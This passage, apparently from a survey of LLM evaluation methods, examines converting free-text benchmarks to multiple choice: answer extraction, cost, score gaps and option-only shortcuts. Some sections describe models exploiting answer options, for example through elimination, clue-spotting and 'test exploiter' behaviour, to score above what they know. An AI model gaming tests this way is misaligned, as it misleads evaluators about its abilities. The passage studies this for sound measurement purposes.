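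### Extracting a letter from the output

Another approach is to let the model write freely. A program then usually searches the output for patterns such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and records no answer if none matches. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and noted which option, if any, each response chose.

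When the prompt specified an answer format, the patterns agreed with the readers almost perfectly (kappa 0.979). Agreement fell to 0.907 without a specified format and to 0.843 when the prompt asked for reasoning first. Letter scoring matched what the models wrote less closely, at 0.941 with the format instruction and 0.747 without it. The readers' agreement with one another never fell below 0.970.

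Most tests count a missing letter as a wrong answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, the patterns found no letter in 0.6% of outputs with a prescribed format and 8.2% of outputs with reasoning. The rate with reasoning was 11.3% in science and technical subjects. Prescribing a format reduces the number of missing letters but can make the models answer less accurately. In the same subjects, mean accuracy was 43.6% with the prescribed format and 47.2% with reasoning, even though extraction was less reliable with reasoning.

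A language model can extract the answer instead. xFinder was trained for this job, and the better of its two versions agreed with the readers more closely than the patterns did when the models reasoned first (0.897). But xFinder also makes errors, especially when a response contradicts itself. In one response, the reasoning places most Venus figurines in Europe, which is option A, but the final answer is "B. Africa". The readers marked such responses as having no valid answer, while xFinder usually reported a letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 of these responses, and the better version detected 1.9% of them.

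xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. Given one set of responses that chose no option, it still reported a letter for 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. Guessing would have made about a quarter correct. A model could thus earn marks for its extractor's knowledge.

Studies disagree on whether trained extractors work better than simple text matching. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 hand-labelled responses to opinion questions, and it classified 99% of test responses correctly, against 55% for string matching. But Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tested classifiers on three questionnaire datasets, and the best did worse than simple pattern matching. Wang and colleagues' extractor was larger and had trained on responses from the models whose responses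 it would later classify, which may explain the difference. A team can check which method works better on its own benchmark by labelling a sample of outputs by hand.

### Letting the model reason first

Letter scoring straight after the question prevents a reasoning model from reasoning first. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five such models on MMLU, and each scored 4 to 12 points higher when it reasoned first. But the tester then has to find the answer in or after a long text in which the model may discuss every option, switch answers and finish with the wording of an option instead of its letter.

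Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to the models' outputs. On MMLU-Pro, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 15.3% with a rule that accepts only a few exact phrases and 68.4% with one that accepts many variants. On MMLU, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models ranked first under the strict rule and last under the more generous one. Rules that look for the phrase "correct answer" also go wrong on questions that ask for the incorrect option, which are common in medical exams.

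Sometimes there is no answer to extract because the model was cut off too early. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs stopped before the reasoning had finished. In a test by Verma on grade-school maths, a Qwen3 model in reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens used them all on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark whose script stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line before it has finished reasoning, so the script collected empty answers. Correcting this raised the score by 85.9 points.

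Jo and colleagues' remedy, Answer Regeneration, is to give the model the question and its own reasoning, add "Answer:", and then apply letter scoring. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. Most of this gain seems to come from identifying the chosen answer more accurately, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when a model with 1 billion parameters did the last step for Qwen3-32B. But a stronger model may add its own knowledge. When Qwen3-8B finished a weaker model's answers, the weaker model's score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend having the tested model finish its own answers.

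### What closed models allow

Letter scoring and continuation scoring both need the model's probabilities, and companies that offer a model only through an online interface often withhold them. Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison for this reason. Extracting the answer from the model's text works for any model, with or without reasoning. Answer Regeneration also works for closed models if the tester reads the second answer as text.

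Some benchmarks mix the methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced maths questions, uses probabilities for open models and written answers for closed ones. It correctly notes that probabilities give the same result every time and need no answer extraction. But with mixed scoring, a closed model's lead of two or three points over an open one could come from the scoring alone.

### Two papers, one label

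Published scores for the same model and benchmark can differ widely depending on how the model's choice is read off and scored. Gu and colleagues collected results on ARC-Challenge from several sources. A public leaderboard that used continuation scoring reported 60.2% for Llama 3 8B and 59.4% for Llama 2 13B. Meta's model card, which used lettered options, reported 78.6% and 67.6%. Both sources used the same questions and 25 worked examples, yet the newer Llama 3 8B leads by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11 points in the model card.

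Qian and colleagues give a more drastic case. They trained six small Norwegian models on different collections of text and scored them with two reasonable setups, one using continuations and the other letters. The setups ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, with the top collection in one coming last in the other. This reversal can't be attributed to the format alone, because the setups also differed in how they turned probabilities into scores and combined the tasks.

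Details that papers seldom report, such as the order of the worked examples in the prompt, can change a model's score. Verma gave a Qwen3 model the same five worked examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

A model's answer can be scored as a letter even if the model never sees the options. In a two-stage method from *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), the model answers in free text, and a second call picks the option closest to that answer, however poor the match. If a model answered the spironolactone question with "hyponatraemia", which is true but not one of the options, the second call would still have to return a letter. It might return C (hypernatraemia), because the word looks similar, or B (hyperkalaemia), which is scored as correct.

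## How much computation and money does conversion save?

A forward pass is one run of a text through a language model. It gives the probability of every token in the text, so one pass can score an answer that the tester supplies, however long it is. When the model writes the answer itself, it needs a new pass for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Hangya and colleagues express the cost of a question as a number of passes:

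- 1 pass to score a single supplied answer
- K passes for continuation scoring, which runs the model once for each of K options
- T passes to write an answer of T tokens

Letter scoring takes 1 forward pass per question because the prompt already contains every option. For a question with four options, continuation scoring takes 4 passes, and generating a 200-token free-text answer takes 200.

In these formulas, T is the maximum output length, but a model normally stops once it has finished, so the limit is a poor guide to the computation and money spent. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 questions, the average output grew by only 2.9 tokens.

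Passes also differ in size. A scoring pass reads the whole prompt and an option, while a writing pass usually handles one new token, because the software stores its earlier work. If the prompt without options has P tokens and each option has L, the model processes roughly this many tokens per question:

- letter scoring: P + KL
- continuation scoring: K(P + L)
- free text: P + T

Suppose the prompt has 900 tokens, and each of the four options and the free-text answer has 100. Continuation scoring then processes 4,000 tokens and free text only 1,000. Continuation scoring can still finish first, because a graphics card processes the tokens of a supplied text in parallel but generates new ones one at a time. The saving is mainly in time, and it shrinks as the prompt and the options get longer.

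### Measured run times

In 2024, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran a Qwen1.5 model with 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, using three RTX 3090 graphics cards. Free-text evaluation took 7 hours, or about 19 seconds per problem, while letter scoring took 13 minutes, or about 0.6 seconds per problem.

Hangya and colleagues timed continuation scoring on one GPU, using three Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the mean run time in minutes and the speed-up over free text.

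| Benchmark | Free text | Multiple choice | Correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 14.8 | 7.1 (2.1×) | 2.4 (6.3×) |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 30.5 | 2.3 (13.4×) | 1.5 (20.5×) |
| SQuAD (reading) | 71.7 | 12.9 (5.5×) | 4.1 (17.4×) |
| HumanEval (code) | 114.9 | 0.9 (131×) | 0.7 (176×) |

Conversion saves the most on code because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens per program, and each converted item has only two options. It saves less on SQuAD because the model has to read a Wikipedia passage along with every option.

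Conversion saves least on GSM8K. Its options in this study are full worked solutions, and the model rereads the prompt's five worked examples for each option. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used bare numbers as options and needed one pass per problem, which probably explains most of the difference between their 32-fold saving and the 2.1-fold saving here. Their free-text run also looks slow, which would inflate their saving. The largest Pythia model finished GSM8K in 27 minutes, while their model, less than five times its size, took more than 15 times as long, though on different hardware.

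The formulas fit these timings fairly well. Scoring four options should take four times as long as scoring one, and it took about three times as long on GSM8K and SQuAD. On TriviaQA it took only 1.5 times as long, perhaps because loading the model and other fixed overhead take up a larger share of a two-minute run.

The average speed-up of more than 35-fold that Hangya and colleagues report depends heavily on code. The four multiple-choice speed-ups average 38, but without code the average is 7. The total time for all four benchmarks falls from 232 minutes to 23, a factor of 10. The 176-fold maximum comes from scoring only the correct answer, which cannot produce an accuracy because there are no wrong options to compare it with.

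### Models that reason before choosing

These savings depend on the model choosing an option without writing anything. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning in either format, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on a medium reasoning setting averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per multiple-choice question. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens before a 10-token answer, replacing the answer with a letter saves less than 1% of the output tokens. Scoring the letters straight after the question, with no reasoning, still takes little computation, but it loses the accuracy that reasoning adds.

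For such models, the choice of model can affect cost more than the question format does. *Medmarks* recorded token use on medical tasks with checkable answers, most of them multiple choice. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged fewer than 500 tokens per question, while GLM 4.7 used more than 2,700 and scored slightly lower. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other commercial models. Most models also wrote more on questions they got wrong, so a harder test costs more to run than an easier one with the same number of questions.

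Lowering a model's reasoning effort can sometimes save money without a measurable loss of accuracy. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5% on 1,273 questions with low reasoning effort and 94.6% with high effort, a difference within the margin of error. But in *Medmarks*, more reasoning raised the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on almost every benchmark, so a team would benefit from comparing the settings on a sample of its own questions first.

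Answer options can even make a model write more. All 17 models that Chandak and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro wrote longer responses with the options than without them. The models typically worked out an answer without using the options first. If that answer was not listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

One question was about the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume. Without options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K and stopped. With ten options, it calculated nearly the same figure, which was not on the list, so it added a step to pick the closest value, 3.2. Both answers were wrong, since the recorded answer is 0.

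Models wrote longer responses to the multiple-choice questions, so free text cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 matched the answers, and less when the smaller Llama 4 Scout did. Matching added little to the cost, which depended mainly on how much the tested models wrote. This July 2025 result applies to models that write before they choose, and doesn't show that free text can compete with letter scoring on price.

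### What the medical token counts include

Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded tokens and costs for twelve models in both formats. Together, the models used 80.5 million tokens, costing $60.60, on 3,076 questions with options, and 21.4 million tokens, costing $18.85, on 2,576 questions without options. An answer took about 2,180 tokens on average with options and 690 without, and a thousand answers cost about $1.64 with options and $0.61 without.

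Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, so the figures support the finding by Chandak and colleagues less than they seem to, despite their larger scale. The counts include both the tokens that models read and those they wrote. Ten of the twelve models used between 1,620 and 1,950 tokens per question with options, and between 180 and 1,270 without. Models that differ so much without options would probably not be so close with them unless most of the tokens came from a long prompt they all received.

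Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.79 per million tokens with options and $3.02 without, which also suggests that the prompt made up a larger share of its tokens when it saw the options. Four short options would not add a thousand tokens, and neither would the PubMedQA abstracts, which only the multiple-choice runs included, but longer instructions or worked examples might. Nananukul and Kejriwal state that they used an identical prompt in all conditions, yet one of their charts shows free-text costs "on an equal-prompt basis", which suggests that the prompts differed in length.

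Qwen 3.5 9B also ran differently in the two formats. It reasoned at length with the options, using about 5,730 tokens per question, but used only 530 without them. It accounts for 22% of the tokens in the multiple-choice runs, and leaving it out lowers the average with options from 2,180 tokens to 1,860. The study is therefore weak evidence that options make models write more.

The $18.85 for free text also excludes the cost of grading the answers with Claude Sonnet 5. Grading cost about $105, but that includes a separate experiment in which the models tried to reconstruct hidden questions from their options, and there is no breakdown.

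By a rough comparison, multiple choice would have cost about $51 for the same 2,576 questions, $32 more than the free-text answers cost before grading. Free text was more expensive overall if those answers accounted for more than about a third of the grader's bill. If they accounted for half, free text cost about $71 in total.

### The price of a grader

Grading answers can cost more than generating them. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, generating answers with five models cost about $20. Using GPT-4o to compare the 4,740 answers with physicians' answers cost another $31, or about 0.65 cents per answer.

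A cheaper grader can greatly reduce the money that conversion saves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, paid $28.70 for 30,780 verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, or less than a tenth of a cent each. But it grades by rubric, a checklist of things a good response should contain, so each response needs many verdicts. The main grader made 110,808 verdicts on 6,156 responses, or 18 per response, which would take about 15 hours at its typical speed of 7,300 verdicts an hour.

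*Medmarks* uses two graders for most of its open-ended tasks to limit either one's bias, so it pays for two sets of verdicts. For HealthBench, it replaced GPT-4.1, which was slow and expensive, with GPT-5 mini as the grader. Multiple choice avoids these grading costs, even when the tested model reasons at length.

### The cost of building the test

None of these run times or token prices includes the cost of writing the options. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took their wrong options from the free-text answers of 60 models, so they first had to run the kind of test that conversion is meant to replace. Hangya and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write theirs. In both cases this is a one-time cost, spread over every later run of the converted test. Nananukul and Kejriwal avoided it because their benchmarks already had options.

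In specialist fields, experts' time can cost far more than computation. Physicians received about 860,000 yen (about $5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar) for writing and reviewing 80 cases for *JHealthBench-L*. The plan allowed an hour per case, with 30 minutes for writing and 15 for each of two reviewers. Fees for commercial models came to $60, which excludes the cost of running other models on the researchers' own or shared hardware. These cases have rubrics instead of options, but experts also need to check the wrong options in medical multiple-choice questions.

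Whether conversion pays depends on how many models will take the test. Let B be the cost of building and reviewing the options. For each model tested, let F be the cost of its free-text answers, G the cost of grading them and M the cost of a multiple-choice run. Conversion breaks even after n models, where

n = B / (F + G − M)

If F + G is no larger than M, as Chandak and colleagues found with a cheap matcher, conversion never pays for itself.

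Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a physician spends five minutes checking the options for each. The review takes 83 hours and costs about $6,000 at the *JHealthBench-L* rate. If physicians instead graded free-text answers at a minute each, they would spend 17 hours on every model. Conversion then breaks even at the fifth model, assuming the models cost the same to run in both formats.

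Conversion saves less money if a model, rather than an expert, grades the free-text answers. At the *ThReadMed-QA* price, grading 1,000 answers costs about $6.50, so conversion would not break even until around the 900th model tested. Experts would still have to check the grader, but they could check a sample of answers.

Developers who test a model throughout training can break even sooner, because letter scoring makes M very small. The 32-billion-parameter run on GSM8K saved about 20 hours of graphics-card time, worth about $40 at $2 an hour, the price *Medmarks* assumes for a much faster card. If each run of a medical benchmark saved that $40 plus the $6.50 for grading, the $6,000 review would pay for itself after about 130 runs.

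## How far do scores fall when the options are taken away, and why?

A free-text test is cheaper to run when converted to multiple choice, but models usually score higher on it. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured this difference in medicine by giving the same models the same questions with and without the options.

### The medical study

The comparison covers twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six providers. Google trained its pair, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, for medicine. All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output as repeatable as possible. They answered 2,576 questions: 1,273 from MedQA-USMLE, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. The free-text runs did not include PubMedQA, whose answers are yes, no or maybe in either format.

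Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free-text answers by answer matching. For each answer, it received the question, the text of the reference answer and the tested model's response, but not the letter of the correct option. It returned a verdict with a short reason.

To check the grader, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of its verdicts, 25 acceptances and 25 rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called one acceptance borderline, because the model had answered "DNA damage" where the reference answer specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The agreement is good, but the veterinarian saw each verdict and its reason before rating it, and the sample is small. Although the veterinarian found no mistakes among the 25 rejections, up to 11% of all the grader's rejections could be wrong (the upper 95% limit). Correcting that many would raise the mean free-text score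 by five to six points.

Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The mean drop was 28.7 points on MedQA-USMLE, 28.4 on MedBullets and 35.6 on MedMCQA. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest overall drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and MedGemma 4B had the largest, from 78.8% to 38.8%. MedGemma 27B had the second-largest, at 37.6 points.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options, but the paper's token counts suggest another possible explanation. Without the options, the two MedGemma models used about 180 and 205 tokens per question, including the prompt, which left little room for reasoning. The other ten models used between 390 and 1,950. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest loss at 36.8 points, reasoned at length with the options and hardly at all without them. These three models may have lost some of their points because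 they reasoned less, not because the options were missing. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, which is exactly average.

### How much can guessing explain?

A model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest should score p + (1 − p)/K. With the free-text score as p and four options, that is

0.509 + 0.491/4 = 0.632

so guessing would lift the average model from 50.9% to 63.2%. It actually scored 82.3%. Guessing therefore explains about 12 of the 31 points and leaves about 19. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not make this calculation themselves, but it matches a measure that Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, call exploitation:

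E = (accuracy with options − 1/K) − accuracy without options × (K − 1)/K

After rearranging, E equals the accuracy with options minus the score the guessing formula predicts. For the medical study, E is 0.19.

The part of the drop that guessing doesn't explain varies between models. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 34.1% of the questions without options, so guessing should have added 8.5 points to its multiple choice score, which leaves another 15 points of its drop to explain. MedGemma 4B lost the most, and guessing should account for 15 points of its drop, leaving another 25. A low free-text score doesn't always go with a large remainder, since Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, at 30.1%, and its remainder is also about 15 points.

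The average model failed 49.1% of the questions in free text. If it still got all the others right when it saw the options, it must have picked the correct option on about 64% of the questions it had failed. Blind guessing would get 25% of these right, and guessing after always ruling out two of the three distractors would get 50%. So either the models do considerably more with the options than discard a couple of implausible ones, or they knew many answers for which they got no credit in the free-text test.

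Guessing, the second possibility, can explain the whole gap only if the free-text scores are far too low. The average model would have to know the answers to 76% of the questions, 25 points more than its free-text score. The veterinarian's review makes it very unlikely that errors in matching answers to the key are that common, but the review did not cover questions that are unfair without their options.

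### What a model can do with the options

A model may recognise an answer that it would not have produced. Chandak and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A program that can check whether any proposed answer is right can solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time. But a program that can only choose between options can't reject a single wrong answer shown on its own, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right.

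When a question has only one correct answer, producing it is harder than checking it. A program that can produce the answer can check any other by comparing the two, but a program that can only check would have to try one text after another until it found the right one. When many answers are correct, checking can be harder. It is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure, for instance with different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to check whether two given networks differ. Scores should therefore fall most when the options are removed from questions with one specific answer, which are the questions most suitable for conversion.

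Options let a model find the right answer by elimination. If it can identify three of four listed drugs as safe in pregnancy, it can select the fourth as the dangerous one with no information about that drug. In calculations, it can work backwards from the options or choose the one closest to its rough result. Options may also contain clues that reveal the answer even without the question.

The list of options also helps a model by ruling out any first answer that isn't on it. Figures from the medical study suggest that this happens often. Of the twelve models' 30,912 free-text answers, 3,892 repeated the correct option word for word, about a quarter of the answers that the grader accepted. Only 482 repeated a distractor word for word, about 3% of those it rejected. If models are as likely to use the exact wording of a distractor as that of a correct option, only about one wrong answer in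 eight was on the list. The options would have ruled out the rest and given the model a reason to try again.

Raman and colleagues tested at what point the options help a model. They ran 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks in several set-ups. In one, the model could reason about the options from the start, and in another, it reasoned about the bare question first, then saw the options and had to give a letter immediately. Scores in the second set-up remained a good proxy for free-text accuracy. In the first, large models scored well above their free-text accuracy, which suggests that much of their gain comes from reasoning about the options rather than just from having a list to match an answer to. This comparison only works for models that can answer without reasoning, since a reasoning model will start reasoning again when it sees the options.

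To make elimination riskier, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option is correct. In one of every K questions, the statement replaced the correct answer and so became the right choice. This reduced the advantage that reasoning models gained from the options. Harder distractors did not reliably reduce that advantage, and they increased it for some models.

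### When the free-text score is too low

Removing the options can also make a question impossible to answer. One MedMCQA item in the medical study reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody can complete without seeing the statements. All twelve models missed this item even with the options, so it does not contribute to the gap, but a similar stem with sound options would widen it. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the complete MedQA-USMLE test set and a fixed random sample of MedMCQA, and they do not describe screening either for such stems.

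MedMCQA probably has many questions that depend on their options. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge which questions from nine benchmarks make sense without their options. GPT-4 first sorted the questions into suitable and unsuitable, then rated the unsuitable ones from 1 to 10 so that some could still pass. Only 2,318 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions (55%) passed. The clinical cases in MedQA-USMLE and MedBullets usually describe a patient at length and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, so they should depend less on their options. This fits the larger drop on MedMCQA.

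Chandak and colleagues screened their questions more carefully. A language model first cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. Two people then checked a sample of 800 and kept the 493 that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer. Of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 126 passed the same check. Without the options, accuracy on those 126 questions still fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best model scored 60%.

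Guessing accounts for a good part of that drop, and ambiguous question stems can't be the main cause. A model that scores 60% without options should gain 10 points by guessing among four options on the questions it can't answer, and a model that scores 40% should gain 15.

A strict grader also lowers the free-text score. Chandak and colleagues required an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "dog" fails when the reference is "Labrador". Numbers had to be within 1%. These rules are sensible, but a list of options shows the model how precise to be, and a bare question often doesn't. The borderline medical answer shows how several causes can overlap in one item. A model that would write only "DNA damage" will probably choose "double-strand breaks" from a list. This could count as recognition, help with the level of detail, or relief from a strict grader, and they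 can't be separated using the scores alone.

Answer matching also rejects correct answers that differ from the reference, as it did with "hyponatraemia" for spironolactone. This can greatly lower scores. Myrzakhan and colleagues tested five models and found that mean scores fell by 55 points on HellaSwag and 10 on MMLU when the options were removed. In HellaSwag, models continue a short scene, which can plausibly go many ways, but the grader had only one continuation to compare with. They left HellaSwag out of their final ranking for this reason. Medical questions about the best next step in treatment can have the same weakness to a smaller degree.

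Chandak and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, where it scored about 52% in free text and much higher with options. On 85% of the questions where the two formats gave different verdicts, the model was right with the options and wrong without them. Vague questions and harsh grading explain little of this gap, because mathematics questions are complete without the options and software can check whether two expressions are equal.

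### A paired test on the news

Chatbots that can look up the answer also score lower without answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots with web search on questions about BBC reports published the same day. The questions, in six languages, ask for details such as a name, a date or a figure. For one day in April 2026, every chatbot answered in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers to 150 questions.

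With five options, the chatbots were right 86.9% of the time. Without options, they were right 70.2% to 71.1% of the time, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Individual chatbots lost 11 to 22 percentage points. The three graders (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) all agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so one grader's quirks can't explain the gap, though all three used the same rubric and reference answers.

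With five options, guessing explains about 6 of the 16 or 17 points. Some of the remaining 10 may arise because news sources report different figures for the same thing. In the wider study, chatbots answered from English reports that put Indian sailors at 10% to 12% of the world's merchant seafarers, while the BBC's Hindi article put them at 7%. A list of options can show which figure is expected if it includes only one of the published figures.

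In the table, the gap is the difference between the two accuracies. The last two columns divide it using the guessing formula. They are rough calculations from the published averages, in percentage points.

| Test | With options | Without options | Gap | Guessing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical exams, unscreened (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| MedMCQA alone, unscreened (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 76.3% | 40.7% | 36 | 15 | 21 |
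| MedMCQA, screened (Myrzakhan and colleagues) | 65.5% | 44.3% | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| MMLU, screened (Myrzakhan and colleagues) | 77.5% | 67.0% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| News questions (Suzgun and colleagues) | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% | 16–17 | 6 | 10–11 |

In the two MedMCQA rows, the remainder is a third as large on the screened questions as on the unscreened ones. Questions that can't be answered without their options could explain much of that difference. If so, the free-text scores in the medical study understate what the models know. But the screened results come from five models released in 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4 as the grader, and those older models may have been worse at exploiting the options. Rerunning the newer models on the screened questions would test this directly.

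### Where the gap is small or reversed

In some tests the options make little difference. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* reports that GPT-4o solved 92.0% of 300 grade-school maths problems in free text and 91.3% with five options. On 300 logic puzzles from bAbI, it scored 82.3% in free text and 80.0% with options. A model that already gets 92% would gain only 1.6 points by guessing among five options on the remaining questions.

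Weaker models varied more. On the puzzles, GPT-3.5 fell from 52.7% in free text to 38.3% with options, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 53.7% to 69.7%. The fifth option in these tests was always "Something else", which was never the right choice in the results above. In another version it was always right, and GPT-3.5's maths score dropped to 16.7%. Some models repeatedly recalculated to reach one of the listed numbers instead of choosing "Something else". Such an option removes part of the advantage of multiple choice, because the correct answer may not be listed.

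Options can also distract a model that reasons well without them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment on HiToM, a test of whether a model can follow what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the scores of reasoning models. When given options, these models often stopped working through the story in order and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Without its reasoning mode, however, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

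In the maths problems, the logic puzzles and HiToM, the model can work out the answer from the text it is given. It doesn't have to recall a drug's name or find a figure on the web, so including the answer in a list of options gives it less new information. This can't be the whole explanation, because MATH problems are also self-contained, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on them with options. The difference may be that those problems were too hard for it, and a model that can't finish a derivation can still test the options or pick the closest one.

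Multiple choice does not always produce higher scores when specialist knowledge matters. On the six patient cases that appear in both formats in *ClinEdge*, the seven systems passed 8 of 42 attempts with options and 12 of 42 without. The cervical spine case accounts for this reversal. Excluding that case, the systems passed 7 of 35 attempts with options and 5 of 35 without. Neither count shows a gap close to the 31 points found on the medical exams.

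Two features of *ClinEdge* probably keep its multiple-choice scores down. Several of its distractors are wrong answers that the systems themselves had given in free text, so a system could find its own mistake among the options. The graders also read the reasoning and failed any response that reached the right option by misreading the scan, so a lucky guess earned nothing. Grading the reasoning may matter more, because the multiple-choice version of MATH also uses models' own wrong answers as distractors, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored far higher on it than in free text. But grading the reasoning requires a doctor to read every response, and conversion to multiple choice is meant to make grading cheap.

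## Can a model pick the right option without using the question?

In the nitrogen question that Gemma 3 27B failed in both formats, nine of the ten options end in "J/K" and the correct one is a bare 0. A clue that reveals the answer without the question is called a choice-only shortcut. Chandak and colleagues found another in a biology question from the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where the correct option lists six cell components and the other nine list three each.

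Converted tests are especially prone to such clues because the correct answer and the distractors usually come from different writers.

### What the options can give away

Length and format are the easiest clues to see, but a model can also pick the option that doesn't fit with the others. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly chose the car engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove, also a correct answer, replaced the car engine, the model picked the glass bottle.

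Some clues to the right option are invisible to a human editor. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested a rule that ignores the question and picks the option with the most closely related text in Wikipedia. For each set of options, a program retrieved the five most relevant passages and matched each one to the option it most resembled. On four sets of science questions with the original distractors, the rule beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points.

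When models wrote the distractors, the result depended on which model was used. The rule scored up to 14 points above guessing with distractors from Qwen3 models, but from 5.6 points below guessing to 1.2 points above it with those from Gemma 4 or GPT-OSS. On a university immunopharmacology exam, it scored 27.4% with the teachers' distractors and 36.2% with those of the smallest Qwen3 model. A score well below chance is also a clue, because a test-taker could do better than guessing by avoiding the most common option.

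### A classifier that never sees the question

Looking for clues one at a time will miss some, so Chandak and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had a separate training set, they used that. Otherwise they trained the model on half of the test set and tested it on the other half.

The table gives the results. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing to the published figures.

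| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, more options) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
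| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The right answer is hardest to pick from the options alone in MMLU, whose questions come from human exams. It is far easier in HellaSwag, which is built like a test converted to multiple choice, with correct endings taken from human texts and wrong ones written by an early language model. A classifier that can tell human from machine writing can pick the right ending without knowing what the scene is about.

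The same clue could explain the result on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4-Turbo added up to six distractors to the original four options. A classifier that recognised all the added distractors would be left with four human-written options. If it then did as well as on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to its actual score of 41%. This may be a coincidence, since MMLU-Pro also contains questions from other sources. But in a fully converted test, a model often writes all the distractors, so recognising its style would leave only the correct answer.

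A classifier can still pick the right option without the question when one model writes all the options. It scored 61% on a copy of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that generates questions and all their options from a document, compared with 39% on the original. A model may word true statements differently from false ones, for instance by making them longer or more careful.

Filtering out flawed questions can also fail. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag questions selected to reduce such flaws. Models prompted with only the options did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better. A filter based on prompting catches the clues that a prompted model uses but can leave others in place.

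These figures are minimums, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed. They also reflect the benchmarks rather than one model's abilities, since DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached similar accuracy on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU. However, DeBERTa learned nothing useful on the benchmarks with ten options.

### Do ordinary models use these clues?

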